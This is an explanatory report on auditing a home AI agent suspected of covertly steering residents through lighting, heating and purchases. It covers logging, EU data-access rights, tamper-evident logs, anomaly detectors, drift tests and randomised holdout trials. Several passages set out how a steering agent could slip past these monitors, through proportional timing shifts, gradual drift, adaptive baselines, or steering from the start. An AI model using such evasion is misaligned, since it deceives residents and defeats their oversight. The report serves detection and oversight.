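The user account linked to an action can misidentify who took it. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude to a home by creating an access token, a long password for programs. Home Assistant ties each token to the account that created it. If a resident creates the token from their own account, the agent's actions appear under the resident's name, and an investigator may mistake them for the resident's overrides. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

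The large commercial platforms keep most of their records on their own servers. Google and Amazon let users look through past requests to their assistants, and both have offered automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. The energy history of a Nest thermostat has covered only the last ten days. These histories help establish what the user asked for, but they do not show which products the assistant passed over or which sellers paid. The companies may also hold technical records that users never see.

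Cars keep detailed records, but mostly about safety. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data for the few seconds around a crash. In the United States, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else usually needs consent or a court order to access them. Under United Nations rules, cars with automated lane keeping must also record when the system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over, and be able to store about six months of these events.

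Neither record would show whether a robotaxi chose its route because a café had paid for it. The evidence would be on the servers of the company that planned the trip.

### The right to data under the EU Data Act

In the European Union, the Data Act lets users demand some of these records. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers connected products such as thermostats and cars, along with the services that make them work. It also covers virtual assistants insofar as they interact with such products. A user can be the owner or someone who rents or leases the product.

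The company that holds the data must give the user whatever data is readily available, free of charge and in a machine-readable format, along with the information needed to interpret it. Where relevant and technically feasible, the company must provide access continuously and in real time. The user can also have the company send the data to someone else, such as an independent investigator, but not to the very large platforms that EU competition rules call gatekeepers.

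The right should usually cover the times, setpoints, commands and overrides in the thermostat record. But the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude information that a company infers or derives from the raw data through further investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. An operator could use this exclusion to withhold the agent's ranking of options or its estimate of when the user goes to bed. The right doesn't cover contracts with sponsors, because they are not data from the thermostat. Companies can also demand confidentiality for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them.

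The Act does not set a minimum period for keeping data, so a user who waits until they suspect something may find that the useful data is gone. Before a sale, the seller must say what kind of data the product generates, whether the data is stored on the device or a remote server and, if applicable, for how long. A buyer can use this information to compare thermostats. For products that go on the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must also make the data directly accessible to the user where that is relevant and feasible.

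Small manufacturers are largely exempt, and in a shared home, anyone who asks for the data needs a legal basis under data protection law to receive personal data about the other residents.

### What a full log would cost

Consider an example home where the agent takes 400 actions a day, counting every lamp, setpoint, reminder and purchase. If each record takes 1 kilobyte, about a page of short text, a year's log takes up:

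400 × 365 × 1 kB = 146,000 kB ≈ 146 MB

A 64-gigabyte memory card could hold more than 400 years of these records. Storing the text of everything the agent read would take more space, but only about 2.9 gigabytes a year even at 20 kilobytes per action. A separate thermometer that took a reading every five minutes would add around 10 megabytes a year.

A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need more than an hour to read one day's log, so in practice software has to pick out the entries worth reading.

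The log's main drawback is that it creates an intimate record of the household. When Bhutani asked Claude a first simple question, Claude gave a summary of the main bedroom, including lights at about 52% brightness, air conditioning at 24.2°C and a media player that was streaming. A year of such entries would show when people slept, when they were away, and perhaps when somebody was ill or had a guest. The investigator needs some of this, since bedtime may be the behaviour the agent is suspected of influencing, but a burglar, an insurer or a hostile former partner could use it too.

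Keeping the log on a device in the home means fewer companies can read it and makes it harder for the operator to alter. But it does not protect residents from each other, because whoever administers the system can usually read everything, and people have used smart-home records against members of their own household. Residents should at least know that the log exists and who can open it.

Deleting entries quickly protects privacy but limits what an investigator can detect. By the earlier estimates, detecting a 30-minute change in bedtime takes 72 nights in total, so a 90-day log would be long enough for that but far too short to detect a 15-minute change.

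One compromise is to delete the full records after 90 days and keep one line per night for a year or two, recording the bedtime, the agent's version and whether the agent controlled the lights. These lines would still be sensitive, but they would not reveal who watched what or which room people were in. A summary of purchases would also need to include the products that the agent passed over, because an audit for bias depends on them.

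### Making changes to the log visible

An operator with something to hide or a resident in a dispute might edit the log. A standard protection is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes the 21:40 entry from 19 to 20 degrees, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint. Sending each day's last fingerprint to someone outside the home makes this recomputation detectable too, without revealing the entries.

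The system can still delete the content of old entries if it keeps their fingerprints. Each entry should then include a random number, which the system deletes with the rest of the content. Without this number, someone could work out what a deleted entry said by computing the fingerprints of likely entries, such as every plausible temperature at 21:40, and seeing which one matched.

Who signs the entries also matters, because a signature made with an agent's own key proves only which agent made the claim, and that agent may be wrong or lying. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to send each other claims with evidence attached, therefore passes an agent's requests to its tools through a separate service. The agent cannot control this service, which signs a record of the requests. The recipient checks the evidence and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The recipient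 still has to take the agent's word for any result that only the agent's own process has reported.

A home could copy this by placing a small recorder between the agent and the devices. The recorder would write the log and hold the signing key, and the agent would have no permission to change either. This setup would have revealed the fault on the watches, because there would have been no command to sign. But it could not verify the agent's stated reason, since a signature on "The user usually lowers the heating around now" proves only that the agent wrote it.

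## Flagging unusual device actions and slow drift

Anomaly detection is the standard way to pick out the log entries worth reading. Software learns a home's normal behaviour, called the baseline, and flags events that do not fit it. Researchers built the detectors described here to catch intruders, hacked devices and faults, and did not test them on an AI agent that was steering a resident. Their error rates therefore come from cruder, more obvious problems.

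### Learning the normal order of events

The simplest baseline counts how often one state of the home follows another. *Aegis+* (Sikder, Babun and Uluagac, 2021) describes a detector that does this, representing the home's state as a row of ones and zeros, one digit per sensor or device. A lamp gets a 1 when it is on, and a thermometer gets a 1 when its reading differs from the previous one.

During training, the software counts how often each recorded state follows each other state. If one state occurred 80 times and the hall light came on next in 60 of those cases, the probability of that step is 60/80, or 75%. Later, the software looks up each new step and raises an alarm if its probability is zero. Someone who walks from the bedroom to the hall has to open the door on the way, so a record that skips the door suggests something is wrong.

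This model is a Markov chain because the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. A home with 14 devices has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible rows, and a few weeks of ordinary life will not produce all of them. A guest can therefore set off alarms by doing harmless things in a new order. Aegis+ can prompt the user to confirm whether a flagged event was harmless and, if so, add it to the baseline.

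This method discards much of the information an investigator of covert influence needs. A fall of two degrees and a fall of a tenth of a degree are both recorded as a 1. Apart from separate settings for weekdays and weekends, the probabilities also don't depend on the time, so cooling a room at 21:40 looks the same as cooling it at noon.

### Adding time and the relations between devices

*Effective Anomaly Detection in Smart Home by Integrating Event Time Intervals* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also uses the time between events to detect anomalies. In its example, an intruder who has obtained the resident's presence sensor triggers the same events as the resident in the same order, but keeps the front door open until leaving, so only the timing reveals the intrusion.

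The software takes a familiar sequence, such as coming home, and averages the gaps between its events. It then scores each new sequence:

score = (events present ÷ events expected) + 3 × (1 − θ/π)

The software finds θ by treating each list of gaps as a vector and measuring the angle between the new gaps and the average ones. A sequence with every event present and gaps in the usual proportions scores 4. The software raises an alarm if the score falls outside a range learned for that activity.

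The angle doesn't detect proportional changes in timing. If the usual gaps are 10, 20 and 30 seconds and the new ones are 20, 40 and 60, the second arrow is longer but points the same way, so θ is zero. An agent that lengthened every gap in an evening routine by the same factor would get a perfect score.

A third kind of baseline describes which device states and readings normally occur together. *HAWatcher* (Fu, Zeng and Du, 2021) starts with guesses based on what each device does, where it is and which automations the home uses. For example, if a smart plug's meter shows high power use, the plug should be switched on. It checks each guess against the log and keeps the ones that hold. It then simulates the home alongside the real one and reports any mismatch.

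These relations can expose a lamp that did not dim when it should have. They are less useful against an agent that actually dims the lamp, because the light sensor then reports a darker room, as the simulation predicts. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the relations can avoid breaking them, and a steering agent might never break one in the first place.

### Learned sequence models

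More recent detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on data from normal days, it reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector uses the size of the error as an anomaly score.

*ARGUS* (Rieger, Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) feeds such a network with device states, readings such as light and temperature, the time of day and whether the user is at home or asleep. It aims to detect normal commands given in the wrong situation, such as unlocking the door while everyone is out. These are closer to covert influence than a broken sensor is, because the command itself looks ordinary. The conference slides give a training period of only seven days.

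*Make Your Home Safe* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a masked-sequence method called SmartGuard. The network first learns to reproduce whole sequences of device commands. After several rounds, the training hides the commands the network reproduces least accurately, so it has to predict them from the rest. This helps with rare but normal behaviour, such as using the oven only at weekends.

SmartGuard also records each command's place in the sequence, its hour and weekday, and how long the device stayed in the resulting state. Without this information, F1, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.68 for detecting commands at the wrong time of day in one dataset.

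SmartGuard gives less weight to commands that are hard to predict, since people sometimes put on music for no particular reason. This reduces false alarms, but it might also make an agent harder to detect if it exerts influence at irregular times.

### What the error rates mean

In the table, precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector catches.

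| Study | Homes and data | Anomalies tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikder and colleagues | 20 users, three home layouts, over 85,000 events in 15 days | Five malicious apps and some faulty devices | With one user, 91.2 to 96.5% accuracy, or 95.5 to 97.5% after user feedback |
| Jiang and colleagues | One resident, 14 devices, 10 days | Missing events; gaps stretched 50-fold | 93%, 88% and 89% accuracy for three activities |
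| Fu and colleagues | Four homes set up for testing | 62 cases of faults and attacks | 97.83% precision, 94.12% recall |
| Rieger and colleagues | Five real homes | Normal commands in the wrong situation | F1 of at least 99.64%; at most 0.03% false alarms |
| Xiao and colleagues | Three datasets of about a month each, with 33 to 36 devices | Ten kinds of inserted behaviour, such as flickering lights and very long showers | 92 to 99.9% recall |

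The averages hide some serious failures. When the resident went to work, Jiang and colleagues' detector caught every stretched gap but only 9 of 20 sequences with a missing event. When the resident used the toilet, it was better at catching missing events than stretched gaps. The stretched gaps were also far from subtle, since a 50-fold stretch turns ten seconds into more than eight minutes.

Aegis+ became less accurate as homes became busier. With four users in a two-storey home, it was right 87% of the time before feedback and 94% after. It raised false alarms on 5 to 10% of harmless activity with one user and 13% with four users in the two-storey home. Feedback cut these rates to between 3 and 7%. The Aegis+ tables list false alarms as false negatives because they treat harmless activity as the "positive" result.

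A detector's score in one home may be a poor guide to its score in another. Xiao and colleagues ran ARGUS and Aegis, the predecessor of Aegis+, on the three datasets they used to test SmartGuard, two of which were public. Depending on the type of anomaly, ARGUS had an F1 score between 0.67 and 0.99, and Aegis between 0.22 and 0.78. Part of the drop from their original scores may reflect an unfair comparison, because the datasets record device commands, whereas ARGUS was designed to use sensor readings too, and because people who propose a new method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. Even so, an investigator should test a detector in the home where it will run before trusting a published figure.

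One way to test a detector is to insert artificial steering into a copy of the log and count how many of the changes the detector flags. For example, the investigator could lower the evening setpoint by half a degree on ten nights, or have the lamps dim 15 minutes earlier.

### Language models as detectors

A language model could in principle read a log without weeks of training in the home and explain its alarms in words. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,000 snapshots of a home at one moment and 2,400 timed sequences of events. Half of each set is normal. The normal samples came from both the homes recorded for ARGUS and GPT-5, and the researchers edited normal samples to create the anomalies.

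Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right for 66.1% of the snapshots and 57.8% of the sequences, according to the abstract. The detailed results imply 59.5% for sequences, which is still not much better than guessing. The table shows how often four of the models caught an anomaly and how often they flagged a normal sample.

| Model | Snapshots: caught | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: caught | Sequences: false alarms |
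|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the anomalous sequences than any other model, largely because it flagged nearly everything. The models were also poor at identifying the devices responsible. On a scale where 1 means exactly the right set of devices, the best score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences.

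The newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so current models may do considerably better. When Zou and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the average F1 on a small set of sequences rose by 7.5%, and GPT-5 improved by 21.4%.

A better score on SmartBench would not show that a model can detect steering, because none of the benchmark's 15 anomaly types covers it. The six types for snapshots are device faults, safety hazards, physically impossible readings, combined hazards, heating or cooling that conflicts with conditions in the home, and activity that conflicts with who is at home. The nine for sequences are device faults, events in the wrong order or at the wrong time, statistical anomalies, safety hazards, climate-control problems, lost connections, conflicting controls, unusual occupancy, and unusual energy use.

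Some of the subtypes could describe the effects of steering. "Baseline deviation" and "distribution shift" would fit a home whose evenings have become cooler. "Ghost device activation" means a device switches on without a clear trigger, and "economic anti-optimization" covers costs that rise when they should have fallen. But these labels describe symptoms, and no category records whether an agent acted for someone other than the resident.

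The method Zou and colleagues used to shorten long sequences also makes covert influence harder to detect. When someone adjusts an air conditioner gradually, the method keeps only the first and last settings, unless something else happens in between that changes the meaning of the steps. This saves space without hiding a flood or a burglary, but the deleted steps may be the evidence of covert influence.

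### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the agent in the example home takes 400 actions a day, of which 2 are steering. A detector catches 95% of steering actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

true alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day

false alarms = 398 × 0.05 = 19.9 a day

share of alarms that are real = 1.9 / (1.9 + 19.9) ≈ 8.7%

The detector correctly classifies about 95% of both innocent actions and actions that steer people, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because innocent actions are far more common. An agent that never steered anyone would still set off about 20 alarms a day, so an alarm on its own is very weak evidence of steering.

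This base-rate problem also makes detectors look more accurate on balanced tests such as SmartBench than they would be in real use. When half the snapshots were anomalous, 92.6% of GPT-5's alarms were correct. If only 2 in 400 snapshots were anomalous, the same error rates would make about 6% of its alarms correct.

The false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for some detectors. Xiao and colleagues set their alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal sequences would exceed it. But their detector judges sequences of actions instead of single actions, so it raises fewer alarms. If each sequence contained ten actions, the home would produce 40 sequences and about two false alarms a day.

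ARGUS reports few false alarms, but it achieved this while detecting events such as a door unlocking in an empty home, and steering actions look much more like normal ones. At its highest reported false alarm rate, 0.03%, it would raise about one false alarm every eight days. If it also caught 95% of steering actions, about 94% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 5% of them, fewer than half of its alarms would be real.

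Another remedy is to check each alarm a second time using different information. Ramkumar, Cai and colleagues (2024) do this for network traffic in *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning*. Their software flags unusual traffic, then works out which security requirement, if any, the traffic would violate. The second step reduced false alarms when it had enough context.

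The second check for steering could test whether anyone requested the action and whether someone else gains from it. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, the home would have about 1.7 true alarms and 2 false ones a day, so 46% would be real. That is few enough to investigate, but the result depends on the log recording requests and payments accurately.

Real anomalies can also have causes other than covert influence. Fu and colleagues found that smart home owners often report "ghost commands", including lights that came on at midnight and a plug that turned itself on and overheated a waffle maker. A detector should flag these events, but the cause would probably be a fault.

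Counting alarms over a longer period can help when single alarms are uninformative. In a month without steering, the example detector would raise about 600 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 24. With two steering actions a day, it would raise about 654, which is just over two standard deviations more and might justify a closer look. The comparison works only if the investigator knows the normal false-alarm rate precisely and the household's routine has not changed.

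### Adding up small changes

An agent could also avoid alarms by changing a setting slowly. Suppose it lowers the average evening setpoint from 21°C by 0.05°C a day, while the setpoint varies from day to day for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The daily shift is a tenth of that standard deviation, so no single day stands out, but after 40 days the average has fallen to 19°C.

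A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means 1.5°C. Ignoring the noise, the drift would not reach that level until day 30. A cumulative-sum test, usually shortened to CUSUM, finds it sooner by adding up small deviations in the same direction. It works as follows:

1. Measure how far each day's setpoint is below the baseline of 21°C.
2. Subtract an allowance, here 0.25°C, so that small ordinary differences do not accumulate.
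3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, here 2.5.

As a formula, if xₜ is the setpoint on day t, the running total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (21 − xₜ) − 0.25)

The reset prevents a long run of warm evenings from building up a negative total that would hide a later fall. The allowance is half the standard deviation of the noise and the threshold is five times that standard deviation, both common choices. The table shows the total for the drift alone, without noise.

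| Day | Setpoint below baseline (°C) | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

The total passes 2.5 on day 15, when the setpoint has fallen by only 0.75°C. In a real home, noise could trigger the alarm several days earlier or later. The last day the total was zero, here day 5, roughly marks when the drift began, and the investigator can compare that date with the dates of updates to the agent.

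With these settings, a pair of tests, one for falls and one for rises, would raise a false alarm about once every 465 days if the noise is independent from day to day and follows a bell curve. Someone who monitored 20 quantities this way, such as brightness, bedtime and spending, should expect one roughly every 23 days.

The alarm shows that the average setpoint has probably moved, but not why. The change of season is one obvious explanation, since a household may want different temperatures in October and December. Comparing evenings with similar outdoor temperatures would remove some of this effect. The resident may also have asked for gradual cuts to save money.

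The test also depends on a fixed baseline. If the software replaced the 21°C baseline with the average of the previous seven days, that average would be only 0.2°C above the falling setpoint, which is less than the allowance. Without noise, the total would then stay at zero however far the setpoint fell.

Several detectors update themselves. ARGUS sets its alarm threshold from the previous day's anomaly scores and the previous threshold, and Aegis+ learns from events that users mark as harmless. Both features reduce false alarms when a household's habits change, but they could also let an agent gradually change what the detector treats as normal. An investigator should keep a dated copy of the original baseline and compare the agent's behaviour with both that copy and the updated baseline.

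### When the agent has steered from the start

Keeping the original baseline does not help if the agent was already influencing the residents when the software recorded it. Suppose the agent has cooled the living room at 21:40 every night since installation. Every detector described here would learn the cooling as normal, and a good one might raise an alarm on a night when the agent didn't cool the room.

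Fu and colleagues assume that training data contain few or no anomalies and that the installed automations are not malicious. Rieger and colleagues train only on harmless data. These assumptions are reasonable when an intruder arrives after training, but a suspected agent may have been present throughout the training period.

The most direct remedy is a baseline from before the agent took control. The household could record its own settings for a month first, or let the agent make suggestions during that month without carrying them out. But few people would wait a month to use something they had just bought, and an ordinary thermostat or lamp may have left no earlier records. Bank statements can at least show which brands the household used to buy. Older data also become less useful as seasons, jobs and family members change. And because people install an agent to change some things, a difference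 from the old baseline may be a change they wanted.

A home can be compared with similar homes in the same week and weather. If the agent keeps one flat at 19°C while most comparable flats stay near 21°C, the difference needs explaining. However, if the other flats use the same agent, it may be steering them too, and the whole group will look normal. Homes with no agent avoid this problem, but their residents may have different habits or less money for heating. Matching homes is also difficult, as the effect of extra residents on Aegis+ suggests, and the comparison requires neighbours or an operator to share intimate data.

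The third option is to ask residents what they want and use their answers as the baseline. A written preference for "21 degrees until 23:00" would make the cooling at 21:40 stand out on the first night. But few people could write such rules for every lamp, purchase and reminder. Rieger and colleagues rejected hand-written rules for their detector because most users lack the experience or motivation to set them up. People also misjudge their own habits, so someone who asks for 21 degrees until 23:00 may have been turning the heating down at 21:30 for years.

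Residents may come to like what the agent does, so they should write down their preferences before it starts work, even if only for a few things such as evening temperature, bedtime and usual brands.

Since these baselines fail for different reasons, an investigator learns more from using two or three of them. If the old thermostat record, the neighbours without an agent and the resident's own note all point to about 21°C, a steady 19°C is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one baseline. If only the neighbours differ, the resident may prefer a cool room. A randomised comparison, which switches the agent's discretion off on some nights, does not need a clean record of the past.

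## Testing whether the agent's actions change the user's behaviour

If an agent dims the living-room lamps at half past nine and the resident goes to bed at ten to eleven, a log can record both events but not when the resident would have gone to bed under brighter lamps. The most reliable way to test whether the dimming changes the resident's bedtime is to choose at random the nights on which the agent may act. Researchers have run randomised trials of heating and cooling controls in thousands of homes. None of the trials described here tested an AI agent that was covertly influencing anyone, so they are mainly useful as examples of method.

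### Why comparing nights in the log misleads

A home agent reacts to its user, so cause can run in both directions. Suppose the agent reads the resident's calendar and usually dims the lamps on evenings before an early meeting. The resident goes to bed at 22:30 on those evenings and at 23:15 on all others, whatever the lamps do. Sixty evenings might look like this:

| Evening | Number | Agent dimmed the lamps | Bedtime |
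|---|---|---|---|
| Before an early meeting | 20 | 18 times | 22:30 |
| Any other | 40 | 4 times | 23:15 |

The average bedtime is 22:38 with dimmed lamps and 23:13 without. An investigator who compared the two averages would find a 35-minute effect, although the lamps did nothing. The order of events doesn't help either, because the agent dims the lamps before bedtime in both cases. Comparing only evenings of the same kind removes the false effect, but the investigator has to know about the meetings to do this, and a real agent may respond to things that nobody wrote down.

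The same problem can hide a real effect. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, a 2026 conference paper by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, evaluates a programme in which a Sacramento utility raises customers' thermostat settings on up to 15 summer days a year. A common way to estimate the savings is to compare those days with the hottest recent days on which the utility did nothing. This underestimates the savings because the utility acts on even hotter days, when homes would otherwise have used more electricity.

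Liddell and colleagues matched each home in the programme with a similar home outside it and compared how much each group's use changed. An investigator could do the same with bedtimes. If residents with the agent went to bed 25 minutes earlier after an update, and residents of similar homes without the agent went to bed 15 minutes earlier over the same weeks, the estimated effect is 25 − 15 = 10 minutes.

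The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. For example, customers who were also on a special tariff saved more electricity. But the utility had recruited people likely to gain from that tariff without changing their habits, so Liddell and colleagues could not tell whether the tariff or the type of customer explained the difference.

### The Ecobee experiment

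Random assignment avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the weather or anyone's calendar. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, used it to study a feature that the thermostat company Ecobee released in August 2019. On weekdays, the feature cooled homes in Ontario before electricity became expensive, then let them warm up during the peak hours, from 11:00 to 17:00, by raising the cooling setpoint 1 to 4°F. The size of the increase depended on a slider that customers could set from 1 (off) to 5, with a default of 4.

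The researchers randomly chose which existing customers Ecobee would invite to turn on Eco+, the software package that contained the feature. Their main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats with motion sensors, 1,319 in invited households and 814 in the others. The experiment was a randomised encouragement design, because customers could refuse the invitation. Blonz and colleagues therefore compared everyone who was invited with everyone who was not. Comparing people who accepted with people who refused would have mixed up the effect of the feature with the differences between those two groups.

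About 80% of the invited households enrolled in Eco+. Many did not enter the details of their electricity tariff, though, and only 367 ended up with the price feature active. During peak hours, air conditioners in invited homes ran for 1.73 fewer minutes per hour than in the other homes. Since the invitation raised the share of homes with an active feature by about 24 percentage points over the period, the effect in a home where the feature was active is roughly:

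1.73 / 0.24 ≈ 7.2 minutes per hour

In the full statistical model, the feature cut air conditioner running time by 7.28 minutes per hour. Air conditioners in the comparison homes ran for 8.25 minutes per hour, so this was an 88% reduction, or about 44 minutes over the six peak hours.

This calculation assumes that the invitation changed nothing in homes where the price feature stayed off. That may not hold, because another 701 invited households enrolled in Eco+ without activating the price feature, and Eco+ had four other components. If any of these components also reduced afternoon cooling, the 88% estimate is too high.

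The researchers also wanted to know how much discomfort the feature caused, so they estimated what temperature each household would have chosen without it. The thermostats recorded temperature, setpoint, running time and motion every five minutes. The researchers used these data to calculate each household's average setpoint for each hour and weekday in July, before the invitations went out. If a household usually chose 72°F on Tuesdays at three o'clock, and the room was at 74°F for that hour in August, they counted 2 degrees of discomfort. They counted none if the sensors detected no motion in that hour.

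| Measure | Effect of the active feature in peak hours |
|---|---|
| Cooling setpoint | 1.68°F higher |
| Air-conditioner running time | 7.28 minutes per hour less |
| Average gap between preferred and actual temperature | 0.20°F wider |
| Largest gap within each hour | 0.25°F wider |
| Motion in the home | No significant change |

The temperature gap widened much less than the setpoint rose, because the rooms took about three hours to become uncomfortably warm and many homes were empty. Among the third of households most often at home, the gap widened by 0.5 to 0.6°F between 7:00 and 19:00. The other two-thirds had no significant increase.

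The discomfort result is less secure than the running-time result. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with other statistical controls in the online appendix to *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*. The invitation's effect on the average gap fell from 0.049°F to between 0.023 and 0.030°F and was no longer statistically significant, while its effect on running time stayed between 1.5 and 2 minutes per hour.

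The July setpoints are also an imperfect guide to what people wanted. Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied nine years of records from 1,263 Californian homes with Ecobee thermostats for *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How*, a 2026 paper from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy. In 63% of the homes, residents used only the built-in schedules, whose temperatures differed little, and apparently never revisited the settings after installation. For such a household, the "preferred" temperature may be whatever someone accepted on the first day. Like any baseline, the July setpoints would also mislead if an agent had already been steering the household.

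### What the residents did

The 88% fall in running time is a change in how the machine operated. To test whether people also changed their behaviour, Blonz and colleagues checked whether occupants reacted to the warmer rooms by leaving the house, turning the feature down or off, or overriding the thermostat.

The motion sensor data showed no sign that people went out more. Most customers (72%) did not change their slider setting between enrolment and the following January, and only 7% turned the feature off after setting it up. Households overrode their thermostats during peak hours on about 5% of summer days, rising to just over 6% when it was hotter than 80°F outside. The 5% figure comes from the weeks before the invitations, so it measures how often these households overrode their thermostats in general, not how they reacted to the feature. When people with the feature did override, they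 cancelled almost all of its change to the setpoint.

A large automatic change in the surroundings therefore had little measurable effect on behaviour. But the measurements could easily have missed smaller effects, such as someone moving to a cooler room or cooking later in the day. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, cite a finding that motion sensors of this type detect people only 33% of the time they are present.

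The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of concealed changes. The customers didn't know they were part of an experiment, but they had accepted an invitation that explained what the feature would do. People might react differently to a change that nobody had told them about.

### Studies in which overrides mattered more

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports two trials with 1,385 Californian households. The researchers randomly chose about half to receive a free smart thermostat. Engineers' models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4% on gas. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.7%, and neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for electricity was nearly 4% either way, so the predicted saving is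 still possible, but the gas result rules out a saving of 4%.

Brandon and colleagues blame the users, because records from 372 homes show that people programmed sensible schedules but overrode them an average of 1.7 times a day, mostly in ways that used more energy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the researchers randomized who received a thermostat, not who overrode it. The tenth of households with the most overrides used much more gas than the comparison group, but they may also have been at home more or felt the cold more. The researchers warn against interpreting this part of the analysis as causal.

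Overrides also matter when a utility controls the thermostat. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* examined 403 Ecobee thermostats in a Californian programme in 2019 and found that overrides halved the cooling savings and had a larger effect in longer events. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar figure but did not measure this themselves. In *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, users overrode 35% of events.

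These studies measured different situations from the Ecobee experiment, which may explain why they seem to contradict it. Utilities usually intervene on very hot days, and their events can last for hours. In one pilot that Kane and Sharma describe, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event. The thermostats in the NBER trials mostly followed schedules that residents had set, so many of those overrides were residents changing their minds. *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance*, an ASHRAE Journal interview with the researcher Brent Huchuk, also reports that overrides affect running time and energy use less than people may initially believe.

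An agent's action and its final effect can differ greatly. For example, an agent that cools the living room every night may have no effect on bedtime if the resident turns the heating back up within half an hour.

### What a missing override means

An operator might argue that users who never override the agent must be content. Blonz and colleagues argue more carefully that, because people occasionally overrode their thermostats, doing so cannot have been very difficult. They take this to suggest that people were usually willing to accept slight discomfort in return for lower bills.

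There is good evidence that effort matters, though. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17-month trial with about 1,000 Canadian households, which earned rewards for using less electricity during three-hour events. One group received remote controls for heaters, water tanks or car chargers and had to use an app to turn the devices down. Another group received the same equipment, but the utility turned the devices down automatically and people had to use the app to prevent this.

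The first group, which had to reduce its own electricity use, cut it by 4.8%. The second group, whose use the utility reduced unless they overrode it, cut it by 26.3%. If the groups were otherwise similar, most of the difference came from whether people had to act to make the reduction or to stop it. Many people in the second group would probably not have chosen to reduce their use themselves, even for money, so their failure to override the utility was not a clear sign of approval.

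The table lists several reasons why nobody might override a drop from 21 to 19°C, and evidence that could distinguish them.

| Reason | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Consent | The resident knows about the change and chooses 19 when asked |
| Indifference | The resident knows about it and has no firm preference |
| Too much trouble | The resident chooses 21 when asked but leaves the thermostat at 19 |
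| Not noticing | The resident cannot say what changed |
| Absence | Motion sensors and phones suggest that nobody was home |

Most of this evidence comes from asking people, because logs don't record what they noticed. Researchers recognised this long before AI agents existed. *Temperature Changes in Residential Dwellings from Direct Control Actions* examines a pilot from 1993 to 1995, partly to find out how aware customers were that a utility was controlling their air conditioners.

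The timing of an override can also help show what prompted it. Kane and Sharma studied records from 27,764 thermostats, mainly those in single-person homes, and found that people who changed the setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who changed it by 8°F did so after about 15. In the example log, the resident raised the setpoint by 1°C (1.8°F) 25 minutes after the agent lowered it, which fits this pattern. A change within a minute or two would suggest that the resident had seen the display or heard the heating switch off, since the room would hardly have cooled.

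An override does not prove that the agent did something wrong. More than half of the manual changes in Kane and Sharma's data reversed a setting that the same user had chosen earlier.

### How to run a holdout test

In a holdout test, chance decides on which nights or in which homes the agent's discretion is switched off. In one home, it could work as follows:

1. Choose one main outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting and the method of analysis, and write them down with a date.
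2. Decide what "off" means. For example, the heating stays at 21°C until 23:00 and the lamps stay at their usual brightness.
3. Draw the schedule at random, with equal numbers of "on" and "off" nights and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends in each group.
4. Allow for effects that carry over from one night to the next.
5. Compare the two groups, keeping every night in the group the draw put it in.

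Choosing the outcome before the test, like naming a suspected sponsor before counting trips, stops investigators from picking whichever result stands out. A public registry can prove that they chose it in advance, but only if they register before the test starts. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Pricing* (Blonz, 2021), the registry entry for the Ecobee trial, lists running time and discomfort as the main outcomes, but it is dated almost two years after the invitations went out, and its summary already includes results. A household could create a dated record by emailing its plan to a friend before the test starts.

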